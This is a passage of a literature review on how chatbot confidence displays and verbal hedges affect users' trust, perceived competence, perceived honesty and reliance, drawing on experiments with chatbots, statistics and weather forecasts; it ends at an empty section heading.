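Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied a similar problem with software in *Investigating intelligibility for uncertain context-aware applications* (2011). A context-aware application uses sensors to infer the user's situation and acts on it. For example, a phone might silence its ringer when its location suggests that its owner is at work. Because such applications can be wrong, designers had proposed making them "intelligible" by having them explain what they had inferred, why, and how certain they were. Lim and Dey suspected that these explanations could backfire if they revealed high uncertainty.

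A large controlled study tested two applications, one that responded to location and one that responded to sound, at different levels of certainty. Explanations helped when certainty was high, but were harmful when an application behaved appropriately and displayed low certainty.

The harm therefore fell on applications that had acted correctly. A lack of other evidence does not easily explain it, because people usually know where they are and what they can hear, so they can often tell whether such an application has guessed correctly. Users may have decided that an unsure application had been right by luck. That would fit the witness research, in which a source's credibility depended on whether its beliefs were justified as well as on whether they were right.

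The study is useful because it examined the effect of adding explanations, which is close to the decision a developer faces. However, these explanations can contain much more than a confidence figure. Users who read why an application made a guess may think less of it because the reasons look weak, and they might not react the same way to a bare percentage. People may also expect different things from a phone that guesses their location than from a chatbot that answers in fluent sentences.

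### What chatbot users said they wanted

The most detailed evidence about chatbots comes from Warren and colleagues, who combined interviews, a survey and an experiment. They first interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29, showing them mock-ups of a conversation about a drug's side effects. All eight thought it would be useful to know how confident a chatbot was, and several said they would use this to decide how much to check its answers. Most preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, though some found percentages vague without an explanation of how the system calculated them.

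The interviewers also asked how people would feel if the display turned out to be misleading. Participants generally thought low confidence in a right answer would be confusing but acceptable. They objected much more to high confidence in a wrong answer. One 17-year-old said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." Several said a low-confidence warning would make a wrong answer less disappointing, and one saw such warnings as a form of openness.

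In their survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month, Warren and colleagues asked how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident. For health advice, 79% considered it important, compared with 59% for everyday needs such as recipes and 42% for games and role-play. Yet asking a chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways people checked its answers, while looking for more information online was among the most common.

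These answers suggest that people want uncertainty displays and would not hold low confidence against a system that proved to be right. But the answers are about imagined situations, as in the telephone survey where people said privacy policies mattered to them. People asked about a low-confidence label in an interview have been told that the system's answer was right, while a real user sees the label first and may never find out whether the answer was right.

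The survey also suggests that the competence penalty might be small because many people already expect chatbots to make mistakes. About 81% of respondents had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, and respondents rated the trustworthiness of AI answers at a moderate 3.14 out of 5 on average. People who already expect mistakes learn less about a chatbot from a warning than people who expect it to always be right.

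### The effect on first impressions

Warren and colleagues showed each of their 5,151 participants a screenshot of one chatbot conversation. The user asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block would accelerate, or what dose of labetalol to take. The researchers chose these topics to represent low, medium and high stakes. Half the versions contained a mistake. The wrong gardening answer recommended daily watering and direct sunlight, and the wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

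Some participants saw the answer alone. Others also saw a label, bubble or percentage (85% or 30%), icons for the answer's sources, or source icons plus a confident or doubtful sentence. Everyone had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating the chatbot.

Among the roughly 4,100 people who saw one of the four formats with a confidence cue, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 for high-confidence answers and 3.62 for low-confidence ones. The gap of 0.15 is roughly a sixth of the standard deviation, which was about 0.9. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw high confidence would give the higher rating about 55% of the time, counting ties as half.

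That effect is small, but getting the answer right had no larger an effect. In the same group, right answers scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Lowering the displayed confidence hurt a chatbot's apparent accuracy about as much as giving a wrong answer, such as recommending five times the usual starting dose or getting Newton's law backwards. Most participants evidently could not tell whether the answers were right, which is when the confidence heuristic should matter most.

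The display reduced perceived accuracy by a similar amount for right and wrong answers, and the two reductions did not differ significantly. The experiment's design partly explains this apparent loss of trust. Warren and colleagues gave right and wrong answers the same mix of high and low confidence, so the displays contained no information about which answers were correct. In a product with a reasonably good confidence signal, more of the low-confidence displays would appear on wrong answers, where the developer wants lower ratings.

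The effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy also did not vary significantly by topic. This gives little support to Warren and colleagues' statement that confidence displays seemed less effective for medical answers. It also doesn't support the prediction that a label would hurt the dose answer more than the physics answer, which showed its working. Perhaps few participants remembered enough physics to check that working. Participants did trust the medical answers less, whichever display they saw.

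People trusted the chatbot most when it used a plain label and least when it used a percentage, although most of the interviewees had said they preferred percentages. The difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. The comparison also combines the 85% and 30% displays, so it can't show whether the 30% display was especially damaging to trust.

### Low confidence compared with no display

The 0.15-point difference is between low and high displayed confidence. Warren and colleagues left the people who saw no display out of this analysis, so it doesn't show how displaying low confidence compares with showing the answer alone. In another analysis they did include people who saw the answer alone, but they pooled high and low confidence within each format. They found no significant difference in perceived accuracy.

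That result would be consistent with answers without a display scoring about halfway between the other two. Showing low confidence would then lower the score by 0.07 or 0.08 points compared with showing nothing. This is only a guess, and the true drop could be close to zero or to the full 0.15.

The ratings also don't measure perceived competence directly. The accuracy question was about the answer, and someone who thinks an answer shown with 30% confidence is less likely to be right has simply understood the display. A loss of perceived competence would show up in answers to the question about how far people would trust the chatbot's responses in general. Warren and colleagues report that high confidence generally led to higher initial trust ratings too, but they don't give separate averages for high and low confidence.

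### After people learn whether the answer was right

In the last stage of their experiment, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot's answer was correct and asked them to rate it again. Correctness now had a very large effect, with trust 1.94 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points when it was wrong. The display format no longer made a significant difference.

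Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among people who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues link the larger fall to research on algorithm aversion, in which people quickly lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. They suggest that a confident error may seem worse because it breaks an expectation the display created. This would match the finding about confident witnesses.

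But the larger fall could simply reflect a higher starting point. Suppose average trust began at 3.30 among people who saw high confidence and 3.14 among people who saw low confidence, and ended at 2.73 in both groups. Trust would have fallen by 0.57 and 0.41, as it did in the experiment, even though nobody had punished the chatbot for overconfidence. The high-confidence display would have added some trust at first, and learning the truth would have removed it. These starting points are invented, but the 0.16 gap between them is plausible because it is about the same as the gap in perceived accuracy.

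Warren and colleagues report the changes in trust for high and low confidence but not the starting and final levels, so different starting levels could still explain the result. They may not fully explain it, however. If they did, and both groups ended at the same level of trust once they knew whether the answer was right, the gap between the groups' changes in trust should have been the same for right and wrong answers. Instead, the gap differed by a statistically significant amount.

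People may have given confident mistakes an extra penalty, or they may have kept some of their higher trust when a confident answer turned out to be right. To find out, a researcher would need to compare people's final trust after a confident wrong answer with their final trust after an unsure wrong answer. In the witness experiments, the confident source ended up less trusted than the unconfident one. A larger drop in trust would not by itself show such a reversal, because trust in the confident source started higher.

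Warren and colleagues' design advice from these results has the same problem. They argue that developers may do better to err towards low confidence, because high confidence in a wrong answer reduced trust more than low confidence in a right one. But trust generally rose when people learned that an answer was right and fell sharply when they learned it was wrong. Most of the difference between the two cases therefore comes from whether the answer was correct, rather than from the confidence displayed.

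### What one screenshot can show

Warren and colleagues also asked participants how likely they would be to use the chatbot. The average rating was 3.58 out of 5 after a right answer and 1.76 after a wrong one. The format of the display had no significant effect, but this does not establish that uncertainty displays have no influence on whether people keep using a chatbot.

Participants answered the question just after the researchers told them whether the chatbot was right. They had seen only one answer, so as far as they knew, the chatbot had been right every time or wrong every time. Almost any other information would seem unimportant by comparison. Real users see many answers and are not told which are correct, so they may have only the chatbot's wording and confidence to judge it by for a long time.

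The experiment may have exaggerated some effects and reduced others. The compulsory 30 seconds probably made participants more likely to notice a small label than they would be while skimming an answer at home. But Warren and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have had less reason to pay attention to the display because they hadn't asked the question and had no decision to make afterwards. Someone about to take a pill might react much more strongly to "30% confident".

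The experiment also can't show what happens when warnings accumulate. A penalty of a tenth of a point would hardly matter if users forgot the warning before the next question. But if they lowered their rating a little more after each low-confidence answer, a chatbot that often gave such answers could end up seeming incompetent. Researchers would need to follow the same people over many answers to find out.

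### The size and timing of the penalty

When people can read a single chatbot answer in full, the penalty is probably no more than about 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and it may be much smaller when the comparison is an answer with no uncertainty display. The penalty can be larger when people have little except the wording to judge by. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants saw only the opening words of an answer, and a hedge made most of them look the answer up. Looking it up was sensible given how little they had seen, so it does not necessarily mean that they thought the chatbot incompetent.

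A system that displays high uncertainty looks less competent as soon as the user notices the display, before they know whether the answer is right. Once they find out, correctness affects their judgment far more than the confidence shown beforehand. Users can quickly find out whether a recipe or a piece of code works. They may not learn for months or longer whether an answer about a drug dose or a legal question was right, and the system can look less competent until they do.

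## When admitting uncertainty makes a source look honest

A low-confidence label can also make a system seem more honest, because people tend to believe a speaker who says something against their own interests. If a car salesperson mentions that the brakes need replacing, the buyer has little reason to doubt it, and may then be more willing to believe what the salesperson says about the engine. A company that sells a chatbot presumably wants it to seem knowledgeable, so when the chatbot prints "30% confident" under an answer, a user may conclude that the company is being candid.

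An admission is good evidence of honesty only if a dishonest source would be unlikely to make it. Suppose a user thinks a company is equally likely to be candid or bluffing. The user expects a candid company's chatbot to show low confidence on 30% of hard questions, and a bluffing company's on 5%. After a low-confidence display, the probability that the company is candid is:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.86

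But the user may suspect that companies add these labels to protect themselves from lawsuits. If a bluffing company would show low confidence on 25% of hard questions, seeing such a label raises the probability that the company is honest only from 50% to about 55%. A warning that every company prints under every answer doesn't change that probability.

### Adding up competence and honesty

A low-confidence label can therefore lower a chatbot's perceived competence and raise its perceived honesty. Suppose users rate both qualities from 1 to 5, and a researcher treats the average as the chatbot's credibility. They first give it 3.8 for competence and 3.4 for honesty, an average of 3.6. After they see the label, the competence score falls by 0.4.

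| Change in competence | Change in honesty | Credibility before | Credibility after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | +0.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| −0.4 | +0.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| −0.4 | +0.1 | 3.6 | 3.45 |

Users may not give competence and honesty equal weight. Someone who needs a drug dose might weight competence three times as heavily. Even the 0.6-point gain in honesty would then leave credibility 0.15 points lower, and honesty would have to rise by 1.2 points to make up for the lost competence. An average may also be the wrong way to combine the scores, because it lets high honesty offset low competence, and nobody should take a dose recommended by someone who is honest but guessing.

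In the middle row the two changes cancel out, so a question about overall trust would miss both. Some evidence suggests that people judge honesty and competence differently after a source admits uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes research by Johnson and Slovic in which numerical ranges made a source look honest and competent to some people and dishonest and incompetent to others. Johnson and Slovic also thought that the general impression of honesty did not offset people's concerns about an agency's competence. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites a study in which 66% of participants thought a source more honest because it discussed the uncertainty in its numbers, but notes that researchers have often found no effect on perceived honesty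 or trust.

A source that admits uncertainty can also seem more honest without seeming less competent. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment by Jensen in which college students read news articles about cancer research. The students rated the scientists as more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the scientists themselves pointed out the limits of their work. A later repeat with people in shopping malls found that trust rose only for the journalists who wrote the articles, not for the scientists. This may be because students are more used to the idea that good research has limits.

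### Facts and numbers in the news

Van der Bles and colleagues ran the most thorough test, with 4,249 people in four online experiments and another 1,531 on the BBC News website. They asked separately about trust in a number and in its source. This distinction is useful for thinking about chatbots because a user can doubt one answer without doubting the system.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, the number of tigers left in India, or the rise in global temperature since 1880. A control group saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how uncertain the figure seemed, how much they trusted it, and how trustworthy they found the writers of the report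 it came from.

People reacted similarly to all three topics. The table shows the average effects across the four online experiments, compared with giving the number alone. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary.

| Rating | Number with a range | Number with an unquantified statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
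| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

People clearly noticed the uncertainty, but they mostly doubted the number rather than its source. Even the unquantified statement reduced trust in the source less than half as much as it reduced trust in the number. Trust in the source fell most clearly in the first experiment. In the other three, neither the range nor the statement lowered it significantly.

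Van der Bles and colleagues argue that the loss of trust in the number is reasonable. A reader who had never thought of unemployment figures as estimates has learned that they are less exact than they looked. It is also reasonable for a chatbot user to doubt an answer marked "30% confident".

These results offer little support, however, for the idea that readers take admitted uncertainty as a sign of honesty. Participants rated how trustworthy the source's people were, which is close to perceived honesty, and admitting uncertainty did not raise the rating. Readers may already have assumed that official statisticians were honest, or they may have seen a range as a routine part of statistics that the statisticians could report without losing anything.

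In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. Participants saw one figure with no context, so they may not have known whether a range of 142,000 was wide. If chatbot users reacted the same way, they would notice that a system was unsure but pay too little attention to how unsure it was.

The fourth experiment used figures on net migration to the UK, a subject that divides public opinion. People with negative attitudes towards immigration trusted the figures and the civil servants responsible for them less, but they reacted to the uncertainty much as everyone else did. But prior beliefs may matter in other settings. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect on trust depended on whether the evidence fitted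 what people already believed.

For the field test, van der Bles and colleagues changed a live BBC News article in October 2019. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, others saw "an estimated 3.9%", and others saw the estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, by 0.19 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians.

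This test also measured the statisticians' perceived competence separately, and there was no significant effect on that either. A large loss of perceived competence is therefore unlikely to have cancelled out a large gain in perceived honesty in the ratings of overall credibility. Those ratings may have shown no effect partly because the statisticians had a good reputation. Readers gave them 5.44 out of 7 for competence and 5.28 for trustworthiness, so one modest range was unlikely to change their minds.

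### The follow-up and the wider evidence

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when people had more reason to care about the numbers. Its first study surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. Others also read that the percentage was uncertain, but saw no range.

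The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the unquantified sentence lowered it by 0.26. The unquantified sentence also lowered trust in the people who produced the number by 0.12 points, while the range had no significant effect on trust in them. The second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, used estimates of daily deaths for the past week or the week ahead. The unquantified sentence again lowered trust in the number, but neither version changed trust in the people who produced it.

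The two studies do not necessarily conflict. In the first, trust in the source fell by only about 0.09 standard deviations. The second was large enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.26 standard deviations between two of its six groups, so it could easily have missed a drop of 0.09. Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in the number or the source in either study.

Reviews of the wider research suggest that communicating uncertainty usually has no effect on trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies found none individually. The result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws. The control group was a common problem, because in some studies it saw a source that sounded certain and in others a source that did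 not mention uncertainty. Most studies also used invented communicators, who had no reputation to gain or lose.

The effect may depend on what the source is unsure about. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting a lack of consensus lowered it by 0.12. Both effects are small, but they suggest that a chatbot risks more credibility by saying that its sources disagree than by admitting that it lacks information.

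Admitting more uncertainty can lower trust, even though it is more candid. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) found that people had more confidence in climate scientists who gave a best and a worst case for sea-level rise. When the scientists also acknowledged that storms could make the effects worse in ways they could not fully predict, trust fell. People seem to value an expert who can say how large the uncertainty is, which is a sign of competence.

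### When people can check the forecast

In most of these experiments, people never found out whether the number was right. Weather forecasts are different because people soon see the actual weather. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) argued in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* that showing uncertainty helps people make better decisions and limits the damage from inaccurate forecasts.

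In an experiment described in LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), 304 students had to keep a town's roads free of ice for 120 simulated winter days. Each day they saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. They then learned the actual temperature, and they earned real money if they did well.

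A control group saw only the expected temperature. Two other groups also saw well-calibrated probabilities of freezing, either as a percentage or as the number of days out of 100. A fourth group saw a decision aid's advice on whether to salt the roads, which was based on the same probabilities, but did not see the probabilities themselves. Among students who began with the more accurate forecasts, average trust on a five-point scale was 2.58 with a percentage and 2.82 with days out of 100, compared with 2.14 in the control group. Students who saw probabilities also made better decisions.

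Advice without the probabilities earned an average of only 2.21, not significantly more than the temperature alone. LeClerc suggests that students who saw only the advice may have thought it was wrong, which would explain the result without assuming that people reward a source for being open. The penalty was so high that salting made sense even when the chance of freezing was as low as 17%, so the aid usually recommended salt, and the salt usually turned out to be unnecessary. Students who saw a 20% chance of freezing would have understood why.

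The students rated how much they trusted the forecast to help them make an informed decision, so the higher ratings may reflect usefulness more than honesty. Openness may still have contributed. Many students in the control group said they salted the roads whenever the forecast was 34°F or lower, two degrees above freezing, so they already allowed for error. *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) suggests that people know all forecasts are uncertain and find those that admit it more plausible. Admitting uncertainty does little harm to a source's perceived competence if the audience never expected certainty.

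The benefit also depended on the early forecasts being accurate. LeClerc doubled the average forecast error for half of the trials. Students who started with these poorer forecasts trusted all types of forecast about equally, and they kept giving low ratings after the forecasts improved. Among students who started with the better forecasts, showing probabilities limited the harm that larger errors did to their decisions, but did not significantly limit the fall in trust. A chatbot that makes several mistakes in its first week might therefore gain little from admitting that it was unsure.

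### When hidden uncertainty comes out

A source that hides its uncertainty may lose trust when people discover it. During the pandemic, some experts argued that officials had overstated their confidence and that public trust fell when the evidence changed, according to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024). But much else was happening at the time, so the fall in trust alone doesn't show that overconfidence caused it.

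*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea in November 2020, before most people knew how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked. The study asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine. One group read that the vaccine was 60% effective. The other read that it was 50% to 70% effective, and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. Both groups then learned that the most reliable research put its effectiveness nearer to 40%.

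Both groups trusted the representative equally at first, although Batteux and colleagues had expected the uncertain announcement to reduce trust. After the new figure came out, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had read the certain announcement, leaving them 0.34 standard deviations less trusting than the others. Their intention to get vaccinated also fell further.

Both groups started with equal trust, so the larger fall cannot simply be the loss of extra trust that a confident statement had earned. That was a possible explanation for the result in Warren and colleagues' chatbot experiment. The cautious announcement limited the loss of trust even though it was also wrong, since the true figure of 40% lay outside its range.

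It is less clear that the cautious representative kept more trust by seeming honest. The confident representative also promised more, saying that the vaccine would "significantly drive down the infection rate" and that restrictions would end, while the cautious one only hoped for this. People may have punished the confident representative for breaking a promise. Those who heard the uncertain announcement may also have coped better with the new figure because they expected the evidence to change. Batteux and colleagues measured trust and confidence in the representative, but neither rating can separate these explanations from a belief that the confident representative had misled people.

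Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, ran a similar experiment with 800 people. A fictitious health authority announced that a new COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to heart muscle inflammation, and either did or did not say that this was uncertain. The findings later changed. Gretton and Mastroianni conclude from this experiment and the one by Batteux and colleagues that admitting uncertainty did not affect trust at first but partly protected it once the evidence changed.

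*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports weaker evidence from real life, based on a survey of people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% of 763 respondents said that communication by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of those people felt that key information had been missing, including uncertainties and harms. But they were explaining their own scepticism after the fact, and might have been just as sceptical if the communication had been more open.

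*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* found the same pattern with artificial agents. Participants worked with an agent that either did or did not include a measure of uncertainty in its advice. Before the agent made a mistake, trust was almost the same in both groups. Afterwards, trust was 0.43 points higher in the group whose agent had given its uncertainty, and it was still 0.35 points higher at the next measurement. Participants rated their overall trust, so the agent may have seemed more honest or may only have warned them that it could be wrong.

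### From a statistics office to a chatbot

These results suggest that a chatbot can admit uncertainty without losing much credibility, and that doing so may help it when it makes a mistake. But most of the evidence concerns statisticians, scientists and officials, who differ from chatbots in several ways.

A chatbot starts with a weaker reputation than statisticians do. BBC readers rated statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 on a seven-point scale, about 70% of the way up, while the average rating of AI answers in Warren and colleagues' survey was just over halfway up its scale. The comparison is rough because the questions and people were different. A weaker reputation leaves more room for perceived honesty to rise, but it also makes it easier for people to believe that the system is unsure because it knows too little.

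Readers can also excuse uncertainty more easily in a statistics office than in a chatbot. Nobody has counted every tiger in India, so any organisation would struggle to give an exact number. A standard drug dose is already known, so a chatbot has no such excuse for being unsure of it. Readers of a news story can also doubt a number while still trusting the statisticians and the journalist. A chatbot finds, judges and presents the information itself, so readers who doubt its answer may more easily come to doubt the system too.

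A chatbot user may also see dozens of confidence displays in a day, while most participants in the experiments on statistics saw one uncertain message. Gretton and Mastroianni knew of no research on whether repeated messages about uncertainty affect trust. The road-salting experiment comes fairly close to testing this, since students saw forecasts for 120 days, but they also learned the true temperature after each one. Chatbot users often get no such feedback. After many "low confidence" labels, they might also start to see them as a standard feature of the product rather than as candid admissions.

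Admitting uncertainty also looks candid only when someone had a reason to hide it. A scientist who admits a weakness risks their reputation, and people can give them credit for that, but a chatbot has no career to protect. If users think a program produces the label automatically, they may find it useful without finding it honest. They are more likely to credit the company, if they think it chose to show uncertainty it could have hidden. Users who suspect that the company mainly wants to avoid blame probably wouldn't give it that credit.

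To find out which reaction is more common, researchers need to ask about honesty separately from competence. The accuracy and trust ratings in Warren and colleagues' experiment don't separate the two. A better questionnaire would ask whether the chatbot knows its subject, whether it admits when it might be wrong, and whether the company is open about its faults. Even then, the answers might be hard to separate. Among the BBC readers, ratings of the statisticians' competence and trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. If chatbot users judge similarly, a display that makes a system look less competent could also make it look less honest, even when the display is accurate.

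## How wording, numbers and placement change the effect

A developer can present a chatbot's doubt in many ways. The chatbot can say "I'm not sure, but", which attributes the doubt to itself, or "It's not clear, but", which attributes it to the question. It can also give a percentage, mark only the doubtful parts of an answer, or explain where the doubt comes from. These choices affect how competent the chatbot looks and what users do next, sometimes in ways the developer did not intend.

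### First-person and impersonal hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large experiments on hedges in chatbot answers. In it, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles. The questions were too hard for most people to answer from memory, but participants could look things up anywhere.

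One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, which Kim and colleagues had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of these answers were wrong. One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. In the second, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but I would guess". In the third, half had an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

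| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to depend on the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Own answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |

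Asterisks mark significant differences from the group that saw no hedges. For people without AI, "agreed" means they reached the same answer on their own.

First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6.1 points and confidence in the AI's answers by 0.29, and raised accuracy by 8.9 points. The effects of impersonal hedges were in the same directions but about half as large, and none was statistically significant.

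When Kim and colleagues compared first-person and impersonal hedges directly, the only significant difference was in willingness to depend on the AI, so their study does not establish that impersonal hedges are weaker. Some of the first-person hedges also called the answer a guess, while the impersonal ones always used "it seems like". Calling an answer a guess suggests less evidence, so that wording, rather than the pronoun, could explain part of the difference.

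People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a significant drop of 13.8 percentage points. Among people who saw first-person hedges, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant. Confidence in the AI's answer fell significantly in both groups, by 0.44 points for first-person hedges and 0.30 for impersonal ones.

One possible explanation is that users blamed "I'm not sure" on the system and became warier of its other answers, but took "It's not clear" as a comment on one question. Participants' own explanations of the hedges give this some support. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group was more likely to mention conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). The confidence ratings fit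 this explanation less well, because they fell more on the answers with first-person hedges.

Kim and colleagues also asked separately about competence and honesty. On average, people who saw first-person hedges rated the system about 0.2 points lower on the two competence questions than people who saw no hedges, and 0.1 points higher on the two questions about honesty and truthfulness. With impersonal hedges, competence ratings were unchanged and honesty ratings were 0.25 points higher. The overall trust score, which included these questions, did not differ significantly between groups, as would be expected if a small drop in competence ratings and a small rise in honesty ratings cancelled out. But the differences are so small that they could be mostly chance, and Kim and colleagues did not test the individual questions for significance.

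### Why accuracy rose, and how much overreliance remained

The rise in accuracy is less impressive given that the most accurate group had no AI. The system was wrong half the time, so anything that made people rely on it less was likely to improve their accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes another finding, that hedging reduced users' confidence and how often they accepted answers but did not improve their accuracy.

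In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table compares people's accuracy on hedged and unhedged answers.

| | Unhedged | Hedged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% | −3.0 |
| First-person hedges, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | +8.4 |
| Impersonal hedges, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% | −11.7 |
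| Impersonal hedges, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% | +15.2 |

These figures suggest that first-person hedges raise users' accuracy when more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong (8.4*w* > 3.0(1 − *w*), where *w* is the share that is wrong). For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. Hedging every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time would therefore probably make users less accurate, but hedging only the answers most likely to be wrong could still help. The thresholds are imprecise because they come from eight questions and an analysis that Kim and colleagues had not planned in advance.

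Hedging reduced overreliance on the AI, but much of it remained. The questions had only two possible answers, so when the AI was wrong, anyone who also answered incorrectly had agreed with it. This happened 67% of the time among people who saw no hedges, 52% when the wrong answer carried an impersonal hedge, and 48% when it carried a first-person one. People without AI gave the same wrong answers only about 35% of the time, so seeing a wrong AI answer made mistakes more likely even when it opened with "I'm not sure".

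### Whether hedges make people check

In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, the figures were 26.9% and 19.2%, and the difference was not significant, although people spent about 23 seconds longer on the hedged answers. Several participants said the uncertainty prompted them to open the links or search for themselves.

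Across all questions, people who saw hedges did not use links or internet searches significantly more than people who saw unhedged AI answers. Having an AI answer at all made a far larger difference. People in the unhedged group searched the internet for only 19.1% of their answers, compared with 92.9% in the group without AI.

Other evidence on checking is limited. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found that people opened an answer's source 70% of the time when the answer contained "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it did not, but only six people took part. Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, argue that such phrases motivate users to verify answers. They studied verification in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, and found positive effects on the user's experience.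 If those effects are typical, developers may be able to encourage checking without making their products unpleasant to use.

### How strong a hedge should be

A hedge can be too strong or too weak. Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. According to UC Irvine (2025), people were significantly less confident in answers with low-confidence wording than in those with medium-confidence wording, and there was a similar difference between medium and high. Users can therefore respond to at least three levels of verbal confidence, so developers can use milder hedges when the model is only slightly uncertain.

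Small differences in wording can strongly affect whether people rely on an answer when they have little other information. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants saw only the opening of each answer, and the share who relied on it varied widely between phrases.

| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
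| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The exact order of the phrases is unreliable because, in a group of 25, one person's answer changes the score by four percentage points. That is the whole difference between "I'm sure it's" (88%) and "I am sure it's" (84%). The difference between "not sure" and "pretty sure" is far too large to be explained this way. If a developer uses "I'm not sure" for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, people may treat that answer as nearly worthless.

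This was a risk with the chatbots of the time. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that their most common hedge was "I'm not sure", which appeared more than three times as often as the next, "I'm not entirely sure". Newer models may use a wider range of phrases.

### Why words make a poor scale

Warren and colleagues cite research showing that people differ widely in what they understand by phrases such as "very confident".

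Suppose a chatbot is 70% sure of an answer and calls it "likely". One reader takes "likely" to mean about 60%, and another takes it to mean about 85%. If both normally check any answer they think has less than a 75% chance of being right, the first will check this one and the second will not. Calibrating the model better would not fix this, because the two readers would still interpret the word differently.

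The model may also use the word differently from both readers. Language models and people quantify such phrases differently, according to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026). A developer who lets a model choose its own hedges therefore needs to test both what the phrases mean to users and how often the hedged answers are right.

Kim and colleagues cite research in which people often preferred verbal expressions of uncertainty to numbers and found them more intuitive. Hedges at the start of an answer are also easy to notice. When asked afterwards, 90.2% of people who had seen first-person hedges and 88.3% of those who had seen impersonal ones said they had noticed them. Fogg calls this quality prominence, and it is one reason Kim and colleagues chose such hedges over information beside the answer, which users might overlook.

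### What a percentage refers to

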